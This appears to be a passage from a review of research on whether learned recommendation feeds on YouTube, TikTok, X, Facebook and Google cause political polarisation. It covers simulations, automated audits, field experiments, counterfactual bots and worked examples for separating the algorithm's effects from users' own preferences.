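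Automated audits found that an account that blindly followed recommendations would reach increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false videos. But records of real viewing did not show recommendations leading many people to such videos. Viewers mostly reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links on other websites, and these videos were uncommon in long sessions driven by recommendations. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) asked how both findings could be true.

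Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulate 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. Extreme videos are valuable to a few users and nearly worthless to everyone else. The recommendation system uses collaborative filtering, offering each user 20 unwatched videos at a time based on what the ten most similar users have watched. It first learns from users who choose according to how much they value each video. The researchers then add new users who choose either at random, like a simple sock puppet, or by value.

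Users who chose videos at random gradually received more far-left and far-right recommendations, whatever they had watched first. For those who started with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 per cent over 20 choices. This drift is modest, since far-right videos made up 12.5 per cent of the catalogue.

Users who chose videos by value behaved differently from those who chose at random. If three of the 20 recommended videos are far-right, a random chooser picks one of them 15 per cent of the time. A centrist who values each of the three one fiftieth as much as any of the other 17 does so only 0.35 per cent of the time. After 20 such screens, the random chooser has watched about three far-right videos, while the centrist has a 7 per cent chance of having watched any. The system learns from these choices. In the simulation, centrists rarely received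 extreme recommendations, and on average users watched less extreme content than they would have if choosing freely from the whole catalogue.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare the simulation to an existence proof. It shows that the two findings can be compatible, but they tested only one set of parameters and kept each user's tastes fixed. If watching a video also increased a user's taste for that kind of video, a rare choice could have lasting effects. Some evidence also suggests that after 2019 YouTube began to steer viewers away from extreme videos in certain contexts.

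### Accounts that choose what to engage with

Newer audits use accounts that behave more like people with preferences, which matters on TikTok because a user's actions strongly affect the feed. *AutoLike* cites a study of real users' data in which 30 to 50 per cent of videos were personalised, and likes and follows had the greatest effect. Another study, described in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), found that TikTok recommended more and more similar videos on broad interests such as food and beauty.

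On a political topic such as gun control, a feed may show more videos about the topic or more videos from one side of the debate, and only the second would be a partisan filter bubble. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Srba, 2026) measures the two changes separately. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that findings from earlier audits were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time.

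In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting with the US election on 5 November 2024. Each account had one of 14 personas, based on census data and a survey of political types. For every post, the language model GPT-4o decided whether someone with that persona would like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. The accounts browsed both of X's feeds every day, so X could learn from their choices over time.

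The table shows how common four types of post were in each feed, followed by the relative change from the Following feed to the For You feed for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts.

| Type of post | Following | For You | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
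| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

Toxic posts contained abusive language, and polarising posts set social groups against each other in moral terms. The baseline differs from Epstein's because the For You feed here includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. The figures therefore reflect both the ranking and the wider range of posts.

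Right-leaning posts gained about equally among both groups, which suggests that the feed tilts right in general more than it responds to each account's politics. Other studies found a similar tilt. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that Twitter's experiment with about two million users found that its algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. Nature Asia reports that in a seven-week experiment in 2023 by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), X's algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets.

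The result for toxic posts complicates Epstein's explanation. None of Morosini's accounts wrote replies, so X could not have learned from angry replies of their own. It may have learned from the replies they opened, or from the behaviour of users who resembled them. Toxic posts can therefore reach left-leaning users more often even if those users never argue, though arguing might add to the effect.

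Morosini and colleagues also instructed the accounts to engage with at least one post in five, far more often than real users do according to Narayanan's figures. The main results are averages over the 24 days, so they do not show whether the gap between the feeds widened as X learned.

### Hostility without a filter bubble

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' explanation for YouTube depends on people seldom choosing what they dislike. That may be reasonable for videos, but on X people can engage with a post because they dislike it. Suppose a user has an 8 per cent chance of liking a post from their own side and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. For a post from the other side, the chances are 0.5 per cent and 2 per cent. The opponent's post ranks higher if a reply counts as more than five likes, so changing that weight can switch the feed from mostly allies to mostly opponents even if the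 user's tastes stay the same.

Models whose feeds select content by similarity cannot represent a feed that favours opponents. If they could, their predictions would again depend on whether opposing content moderates people, as in Rossi's model, or repels them, as in Lin's. Neither model includes affective polarisation, which might increase either way.

Common measures of diversity would miss this harm. If posts from opponents rose from 10 to 30 per cent of someone's feed, an auditor looking for filter bubbles would record an improvement. But if most of the new posts were insults, the user might come to dislike opponents more. The immediate reactions in Milli's study are consistent with this. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested this effect experimentally by changing how much partisan hostility people saw on X.

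Both patterns can occur on one platform. In Morosini's audit, the For You feed showed left-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts and many more toxic posts, while it showed right-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts and fewer left-leaning ones. Across all accounts, left-leaning posts fell by an average of 6.1 per cent, which was not statistically significant, so the average did not reveal that right-leaning accounts had narrower feeds.

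## Field experiments on whether learned feeds change political attitudes

Researchers randomly assign users to different feeds and survey them afterwards to test whether a hostile or one-sided feed changes their opinions or feelings. This effect is one link in the feedback loop, and many models include it only as an assumption.

### Chronological feeds in the 2020 US election

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran a set of experiments with outside academics around the 2020 US presidential election. According to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, nearly 200,000 people took part, all of whom volunteered after seeing an invitation in their feeds.

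*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of ranking. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers randomly assigned about 23,000 Facebook users to either a reverse-chronological feed or the usual algorithm, and they ran a parallel test on Instagram. The chronological feed stopped the learned model from choosing the order of posts, but people kept their friends, groups and followed pages, including any that the platform had suggested.

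People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. After three months, the researchers found no significant effect on disagreement about issues or on affective polarisation. But the treatment changed several things at once, and some of their effects could have cancelled out. For example, seeing less uncivil language might make people warmer towards opponents, while seeing more content from untrustworthy sources might make them colder.

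Guess also led a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 users for three months (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). This did not detectably change their opinions either.

### The dispute over the comparison feed

Facebook's ranking changed while the chronological experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had reported a 40.9 per cent lower share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of all news views fell by about 24 per cent after election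 day. The period they identify began on 3 November and covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days, so the temporary changes may explain much of the reported difference between the feeds.

In a reply quoted in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Guess and colleagues agreed that their results apply only to the algorithm Facebook used at the time. They maintained that the original paper had acknowledged this limit and that their overall conclusions stand. Meta told the editor of *Science*, which published the study, that it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the measures publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely.

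Bagchi and colleagues measured what news people saw, not their attitudes, so they do not show that Facebook's ordinary algorithm polarises people. But their criticism narrows the original finding. The experiment compared the chronological feed with the emergency version of the algorithmic feed. If the ordinary version carries more misinformation and partisan news, the experiment could not have detected any harm that the emergency measures prevented.

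### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithmic feed but changed its content. They studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts, political or not, from friends, groups and pages on the user's own political side. The control group kept the normal feed. The experiment reduced the kind of exposure that, according to echo chamber theories, causes polarisation.

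| Source of posts | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The researchers then measured eight political outcomes, including affective polarisation, the extremity of people's ideology and belief in false claims. None changed significantly, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any outcome. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The emergency ranking changes affect this result less than they affect the result of the chronological-feed experiment, because both groups here used the algorithmic feed and presumably received the same changes.

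Most of the like-minded content removed from users' feeds had little to do with politics. On a typical day, treated users saw 92 posts from like-minded sources instead of 143. Political posts made up about 7 per cent of the median Facebook user's feed. If the same share applies to the 51 missing posts, the experiment removed only three or four like-minded political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues point out that people get political information from many other places, such as television and friends.

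The treated users were also more likely than the control group to engage with each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to engage with each post from the other side. The experiment therefore changed what the feed showed them but did not remove the selective engagement that a recommendation algorithm learns from. Without the experimenters' adjustment, a feed that learned from these reactions might have brought the like-minded posts back.

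For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced exposure to like-minded sources. They acknowledge that increasing it might have a larger effect, and that their design cannot detect any changes that years of Facebook use had already caused.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2023 experiment that tested the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and of switching it off. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand.

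This design contains two experiments. The first compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The second compared people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological feed with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed. The table gives the differences in percentage points. Only the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant.

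| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policies and current events. Turning it off moved people an estimated 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, whereas a reversible effect would have moved them about 0.12 in the opposite direction. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, because the estimate for turning the algorithm off came from a group three times as large.

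Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because people keep following accounts that the algorithm led them to. For example, a user who tries the algorithmic feed might see a post by a conservative activist and follow that person. If the user later returns to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear there. Turning off the algorithm therefore stops the feedback loop through posts, but the effects of the loop through followed accounts remain.

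The data on followed accounts support this explanation. People who switched to the algorithm followed a larger number of conservative activists, but not of liberal ones. The researchers also reconstructed the chronological feeds that these people would have seen after the experiment. Posts by conservative accounts were 60 per cent more common in these feeds than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who turned the algorithm off did not significantly change the types of account they followed.

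The same mechanism could help explain why a chronological feed had no measurable effect on attitudes on Facebook in 2020. Gauthier and colleagues note that experiments in which people deactivate their accounts have produced political effects. In 2018, for example, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. Deactivation removes followed accounts along with the algorithm, but it also removes everything else on the platform, so it does not isolate the effect of ranking.

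The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. No participant had the algorithm turned on and then off again, which would have shown whether the new opinions last as long as the new follows. Data on followed accounts were available for only 556 of the roughly 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed. People who began on that feed had chosen a setting that was not X's default, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who like to control their own feed may still react differently to an algorithm. Many of them had probably used the algorithmic feed before, so the experiment may show the effect of returning to it rather than of seeing it for the first time.

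*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also compared X's two feeds in an experiment. The intervention quickly and substantially changed the news people saw, but their attitudes and perceptions stayed largely the same.

### Why a conservative shift is not the same as polarisation

If a feed moves everyone in the same direction by the same amount, the population's average opinion changes but the gap between political groups does not. Suppose that on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), the average Democrat is at −0.40 and the average Republican at +0.40. If X's algorithm moves both 0.05 to the right, they are still 0.80 apart. If it moves only the Republicans, the gap grows to 0.85, and opinion polarisation has increased.

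Gauthier and colleagues' results look more like the second case. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The algorithm may therefore have widened the gap on some issues, but the researchers caution that their sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably.

Turning the algorithm on had no detectable effect on a combined measure of affective polarisation and party loyalty. The estimated effect was −0.004 standard deviations, and its reported significance level implies that an effect larger than about 0.04 in either direction is unlikely. People can evidently adopt more conservative views on Trump or Ukraine without changing party or growing colder towards the other party, at least over seven weeks.

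### Moving hostile posts up or down

Feelings towards political opponents did change when researchers specifically targeted hostile posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign, which they reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

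Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed before they saw it. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Before the intervention, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

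After three days without changes, the extension reranked the feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed stayed in its original order. The day after the reranking ended, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100.

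| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of growth in affective polarisation in the United States. The comparison shows how large the changes were, but the national trend lasted, and nobody checked whether the experiment's effects did. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, and more with the hostile one, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

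The two changes in warmth are about the same size, although the first treatment altered exposure four times as much. Chance could explain this, since both confidence intervals are wide and come close to zero. Or the added posts may have been more effective because they all came from the user's own side, whereas the removed posts included attacks on that side as well.

This experiment is the clearest evidence that what a feed shows can change affective polarisation. It does not measure how much X's learning from users contributes, because it compared X's feed with versions that the researchers had altered, not with a feed that never learned from users. Audits have found that X's algorithm favours hostile posts, but in this sample hostile political posts received no more engagement than moderate ones. It is therefore unclear whether ranking by engagement would have favoured them over other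 political posts. Time spent and likes did not differ significantly between the treated and control groups, which suggests that a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement.

The result can be reconciled with the null findings. If warmth ratings have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a change of 2.11 degrees is about 0.1 standard deviations, which is close to the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. Their treatment also removed far less hostility, cutting uncivil posts only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of the feed. On X, turning on the algorithm changed many things besides hostility, such as the amount of entertainment in the feed.

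The political side a post comes from has a less consistent effect. Piccardi and colleagues cite two field experiments that increased people's exposure to the other party. Polarisation fell in Levy (2021) but rose in Bail and colleagues (2018). There is therefore some experimental support both for models in which opposing content moderates people and for models in which it repels them.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

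Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website resembling YouTube so that they could control the recommendations in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They recruited 8,883 people in the United States across four studies between 2021 and 2024. The first study used videos about gun control and the others used videos about the minimum wage.

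In the first three studies, each person watched an opening video and then chose four more, one at a time, each from four real YouTube recommendations. The "balanced" system offered two videos from each side of the debate, while the "slanted" one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Liberals and conservatives began with a video they were likely to agree with, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side. A session lasted 23 minutes on average.

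The researchers measured attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Most comparisons between the slanted and balanced systems showed no significant effect on policy attitudes. The two exceptions were in the third study, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The researchers found no convincing effect on affective polarisation.

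The fourth study tested the "rabbit hole" idea by showing people a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increasingly extreme series had no additional effect on their attitudes.

The slanted system in the first three studies created a mild filter bubble. Because it responded only to the last video, a single choice from the other side reversed its slant. Someone who picks at random has a 75 per cent chance of watching a video from the original side at the first choice, 62.5 per cent at the second, 56 per cent at the third and 53 per cent at the fourth. With the balanced system, the chance is always 50 per cent. Over four choices, the slanted system therefore adds, on average, less than half a video from the original side.

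Liu and colleagues did not detect an effect of the algorithm, but they argue that their experiment could have, because it detected an effect of the opening video. With slanted recommendations, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. But by the same calculation, switching the opening video changes the political side of nearly two of the five videos a person watches, about four times as many as switching the algorithm does. The estimated effects of the opening video were two to three times the smallest effect of the algorithm that the studies could reliably detect. If persuasion is proportional to exposure, the algorithm's effect would be about a quarter of the opening video's, which is too small to detect reliably.

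The experiment also left out most of the feedback loop. Users' choices affected the next set of recommendations, but the system didn't store them beyond that and never retrained a model. The experiment therefore tests whether slanted recommendations change attitudes in one sitting, and gives fairly strong evidence against large, immediate effects.

Liu and colleagues also describe a longer study by Haroon and colleagues, which followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudging these users' recommendations increased the amount of balanced news they watched, but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

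### What null results can and cannot rule out

If a feed changes attitudes over many years, an experiment lasting a few weeks or months will measure only the beginning of the change. In the model by Rossi and colleagues, each article moves the reader's opinion a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the point where it will settle. Suppose attitudes behave the same way, and a change of feed would eventually shift them by 0.5 standard deviations. The effect an experiment finds then depends on how long people take to cover half that distance.

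| Time to cover half the distance | Effect after 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1 year | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The three-month experiment by Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 or more. This excludes the first two rows, but not the last two, for the change of feed they tested. The result also counts against applying the weights in Rossi's worked example to political attitudes on Facebook. With those weights, a reader covers 97 per cent of the distance in ten articles, so any sizeable effect should have been visible within days.

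The surviving rows can still be tested. If people take five years to cover half the distance, a three-month experiment has almost no chance of detecting the effect, but a five-year study should find a quarter of a standard deviation. If a modeller says only that the effect is slow, without saying how large it becomes or when, no null result could contradict the theory. Slowness is also limited as an explanation, because the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows that feelings towards opponents can change within a week.

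These calculations assume that a better feed undoes the effects of a worse one as fast as the worse one produced them. If people keep the opinions they have formed or the accounts they have followed, turning an algorithm off may have no effect however long the experiment lasts. A researcher quoted by Stanford GSB similarly says that the 2020 results do not rule out social media having created polarisation in the past. A model with lasting effects should therefore predict what happens when people start using a feed, and Nyhan and colleagues call for experiments on new users. In their data, the treatment had no greater effect on people who had joined Facebook earlier. This counts against reversible harm that builds up over years of use, but not against permanent harm.

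Experiments that assign feeds to individuals also miss effects that depend on everyone using the same system, such as changes in what people post. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate how the chronological feed tested by Gauthier and colleagues would affect a whole debate. In the model, the feed consistently reduced structural segregation, the division of the debate into separate groups, although the experiment had found no change in individuals' affective polarisation. The two results are compatible, because people can take part in a less divided debate and still dislike their opponents just as much. The experiment on individuals could not test the model's predicted reduction in segregation.

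## Separating the algorithm's contribution from people's own preferences

Experiments that switch people between feeds show the effect of the change, but not how much of what people already read or believe is due to the algorithm and how much to their own preferences. Several groups of researchers have tried to separate the two, mostly for what people read, because reading leaves a record, but the calculation is difficult even with a perfect record.

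### Why the two contributions do not add up

Suppose a user clicks on 70 per cent of the items in their feed that fit their politics (congenial items) and on 30 per cent of the others. An indifferent user clicks on both kinds at the same rate. The table shows what share of each user's clicks go to congenial items.

| | Balanced feed | Feed with 80% congenial items |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent user | 50% | 80% |
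| Selective user | 70% | 90% |

The 90 per cent figure is based on 100 items on the tilted feed, 80 of them congenial. The selective user clicks on 56 of the congenial items and 6 of the other 20, so 56 of the 62 clicks are congenial.

Selectivity alone adds 20 points to the initial 50, and the tilted feed alone adds 30. Together they add 40 points, not 50, because a feed that is already 80 per cent congenial leaves the user few uncongenial items to skip. The contribution attributed to each therefore depends on which is counted first. An analyst who starts with selectivity attributes 20 points to each, while one who starts with the feed attributes 30 to the feed and 10 to selectivity.

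The order of the two effects doesn't matter if the analyst works with odds, because selectivity always multiplies the odds of a congenial click by 7/3 and the feed always multiplies them by 4. On a logarithmic scale, the feed then accounts for 62 per cent of the increase. But choosing odds over percentages is as arbitrary as choosing an order, since nothing in the data makes odds the better measure.

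All these calculations take the feed's 80 per cent as given, although the feed learned it from the user. Suppose the feed starts out balanced and copies the mix of the user's latest clicks each time it retrains. Its congenial share rises from 50 to 70 per cent and then to 84, while an indifferent user's feed stays at 50. The 40-point increase would not have happened at all without the user's selectivity, and it would have been half as large without the feed's learning, so there is no single answer to which of the two caused it.

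Algorithmic polarisation is a narrower idea, because it covers only the difference between how polarised people are with a feed that learns from them and how polarised the same people would be with one that does not. For these clicks, the difference is 20 points when the comparison is a balanced feed.

### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) tracked political news through three stages: what people's friends shared, what Facebook's ranking showed them, and what they clicked on. The data covered 10.1 million US users who stated their ideology on their profiles. A story counted as cross-cutting if it was shared mainly by people on the other ideological side.

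| Cross-cutting share of political news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| After ranking | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| After clicks | 21.5% | 29.8% |

The figures for ranking and clicks follow from relative effects that the paper reports. Ranking made a cross-cutting story less likely to appear than a congenial one, by 8 per cent for liberals and 5 per cent for conservatives. Liberals were then 6 per cent less likely to click on it, and conservatives 17 per cent. (A summary that *Science* printed with the article gives reductions of about 15 per cent for ranking and 70 per cent for clicks, which do not match the article's own text.)

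In Bakshy and colleagues' data, conservatives' own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the ranking algorithm did, but the algorithm had the larger effect on liberals. Their general conclusion that choices limit exposure more than algorithms do therefore holds only for the conservatives. Who people were friends with had a larger effect than either choices or ranking.

The method treats everything Facebook had already learned about its users as fixed. The ranking took account of which websites each person had clicked on before, so its effect includes the effects of earlier choices, which had depended on earlier rankings. The researchers, all three employed by Facebook, also compared clicks on stories at the same position in the feed, since people click less on links further down. If ranking placed a visible cross-cutting story lower, the method attributed the lost clicks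 to neither ranking nor choice.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci objected to comparing the algorithm's effect with that of users' own choices. In Live Science's *Does Facebook Shelter People from Different Opinions?*, Tufekci said the results conclusively showed that the algorithm reduces the diversity of what people see, and likened the comparison to a question about trans fats newly added to French fries. People have always picked agreeable news, so an algorithm that narrows their reading further can matter even if its effect is smaller.

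### What Google shows and what people visit

Search gives users more control than a feed because they type the query. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recorded what Google showed people and which websites they visited, using a browser extension that volunteers installed around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The researchers scored each news website from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table gives the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

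| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results that people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites that people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

For comparison, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* are 0.026 apart on this scale. Google showed the two sides similar news, and their search terms and demographics largely explained the small differences. The final version of the study, published in 2023, analysed search results for 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University.

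Robertson and colleagues attribute the wider gaps mainly to users' own choices. But people reached some of the sites they visited through links on social media, so other platforms' algorithms may have contributed to the largest gap. Feeds can also influence queries, since someone may search for a phrase they first saw there. The study is good evidence that Google's results were not a strong filter bubble, but much weaker evidence that algorithms elsewhere had not shaped people's preferences.

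### Bots that copy a viewer and then stop choosing

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate what users would have watched if they had only followed recommendations. They took 125 real viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, including 93 from a group that watched mostly far-right political content. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then copied the real person for another 60 videos. Each of the other three followed a fixed rule, always choosing the top sidebar video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video.

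On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Another experiment, with far-left viewers, gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations, if they have any effect, make it more moderate.

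The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube pulls passive viewers towards extremes, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. It is less informative about the feedback loop, because it had no comparison bots whose feeds did not learn. In the worked example, 90 per cent of the selective user's clicks are on congenial items, compared with 80 per cent for a bot that picks at random from the same feed. Under the experiment's method, the 10-point difference would be attributed to the user's preference, and the feed would look moderating. Yet the same feed raised the user's share from 70 to 90 per cent, so a feed can make a user's viewing more partisan even if the feed is less partisan than the user.

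The bots also do not simulate how recommendations might change a person's preferences. If earlier recommendations had given the real person a taste for far-right videos, the copied history would reflect that taste, and the method would count it as the person's own preference.

Another experiment in the paper measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user stops watching far-right videos. Some bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Bots that kept watching far-right content kept getting sidebar recommendations almost as partisan as before. So YouTube did tailor the sidebar to partisan viewing, but the effect faded soon after the viewing changed.

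Path dependence is less likely when recommendations depend mostly on recent viewing. If an accidental click changes the sidebar's recommendations, a few dozen ordinary choices will correct them, unless the user's taste has changed by then. The homepage took longer to adjust when the far-right history was longer, so an accidental click could have a longer effect there. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to viewers who watch at a normal pace.

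### Following, seeing and retweeting

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used data from the 2022 US midterm elections to separate the recommender's influence from that of the accounts people follow. It found that the politics of those accounts strongly influenced what users saw, with or without the recommender. The recommender also changed how much election content appeared, which side it came from and how often it included rumours. The study treats the follow network as the user's baseline preference and does not examine how the feed responds to engagement. On X, however, people kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to, so a follow network can partly reflect the algorithm's influence.

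*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* models what users see separately from what they choose to retweet. One set of equations estimates how many posts each user saw from each politician or news outlet, based on the user's past retweets, the retweets of similar users and how often the outlet posted. Another gives the chance that the user retweets a post after seeing it. The researchers fitted the model to retweets in Italy from 2018 to 2022. It described the next month's retweets better than copying the previous month's retweets did in 54 of 55 cases.

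In simulations that changed one part at a time, a chronological feed made the debate less segregated. But two measures that change how users respond to posts, a set of short videos about manipulation techniques and a reminder to think about accuracy, hardly affected segregation.

This result suggests that exposure matters more than choice, whereas the Facebook, Google and YouTube studies suggest the opposite. The conflict is smaller than it looks, partly because the two behavioural measures have weak effects and concern only untrustworthy sources, while the chronological feed changes everything a user sees. The researchers also had no record of what users saw, so the split between seeing and choosing depends on the model's equations. Simulated users can never start retweeting an outlet they ignored the month before, so the model omits an important way a feed can change someone.

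### Groups and countries with different internet use

*Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) found that political polarisation among US adults grew most in the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. If online feeds were the main cause, it should have grown most among the people who spend the most time online. Eight of the paper's nine measures of polarisation, and an index of all nine, rose more among people over 75 than among adults under 40. The comparison covers 1996 to 2016, according to Brown University (2017).

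Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, later compared twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. They measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards others, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the United States this gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020, the largest increase among the twelve. It grew more slowly in five others and shrank in six, including Sweden and Germany. Countries where online news spread faster did not generally polarise faster.

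Both comparisons make it unlikely that the internet is the main cause of the American trend, but neither isolates the effect of feeds that learn from their users. People can read news online without using a recommender, and the US comparison starts years before social media existed. The international comparison is also harder to interpret because affective polarisation rose after 2000 in ten of the twelve countries, all except Britain and Germany. With so few countries and irregular surveys, it is hard to separate the effect of online news from that of everything else that changed.

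Feeds could also polarise older people who never use them, if politicians and television channels take more extreme positions in response to what spreads online. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Boxell and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that these indirect effects would have to be quite large for the internet to be the main cause of polarisation.

Some studies with stronger designs do find an effect. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes causal studies in established democracies in which social media and internet use increased political polarisation. The findings are consistent if digital media add to polarisation but are not the main reason for its long rise. The causal studies do not isolate the algorithm's effect either, because going online also gives people new websites and contacts and more news.

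### Tests that could tell the loop from fixed preferences

More direct tests would change part of the loop and then measure people's opinions outside the platform. The table compares the results expected if the loop changes people's preferences with those expected if the preferences are fixed.

| Test | If the loop changes people | If preferences are fixed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose new users' early recommendations at random | Groups that started alike keep different opinions | Opinions stay alike | Control of the platform's feed |
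| Stop retraining for some users | Their opinions drift less than those of other users | Both groups' opinions stay alike | Control of the platform's training |
| Return some users to a neutral feed | Opinions move back, unless the change is permanent | Opinions do not respond | A feed setting that users can change |
| Compare what users see with what they choose | Choices from a random sample of items change over time | Choices from such a sample stay the same | Records of exposure and some random items |

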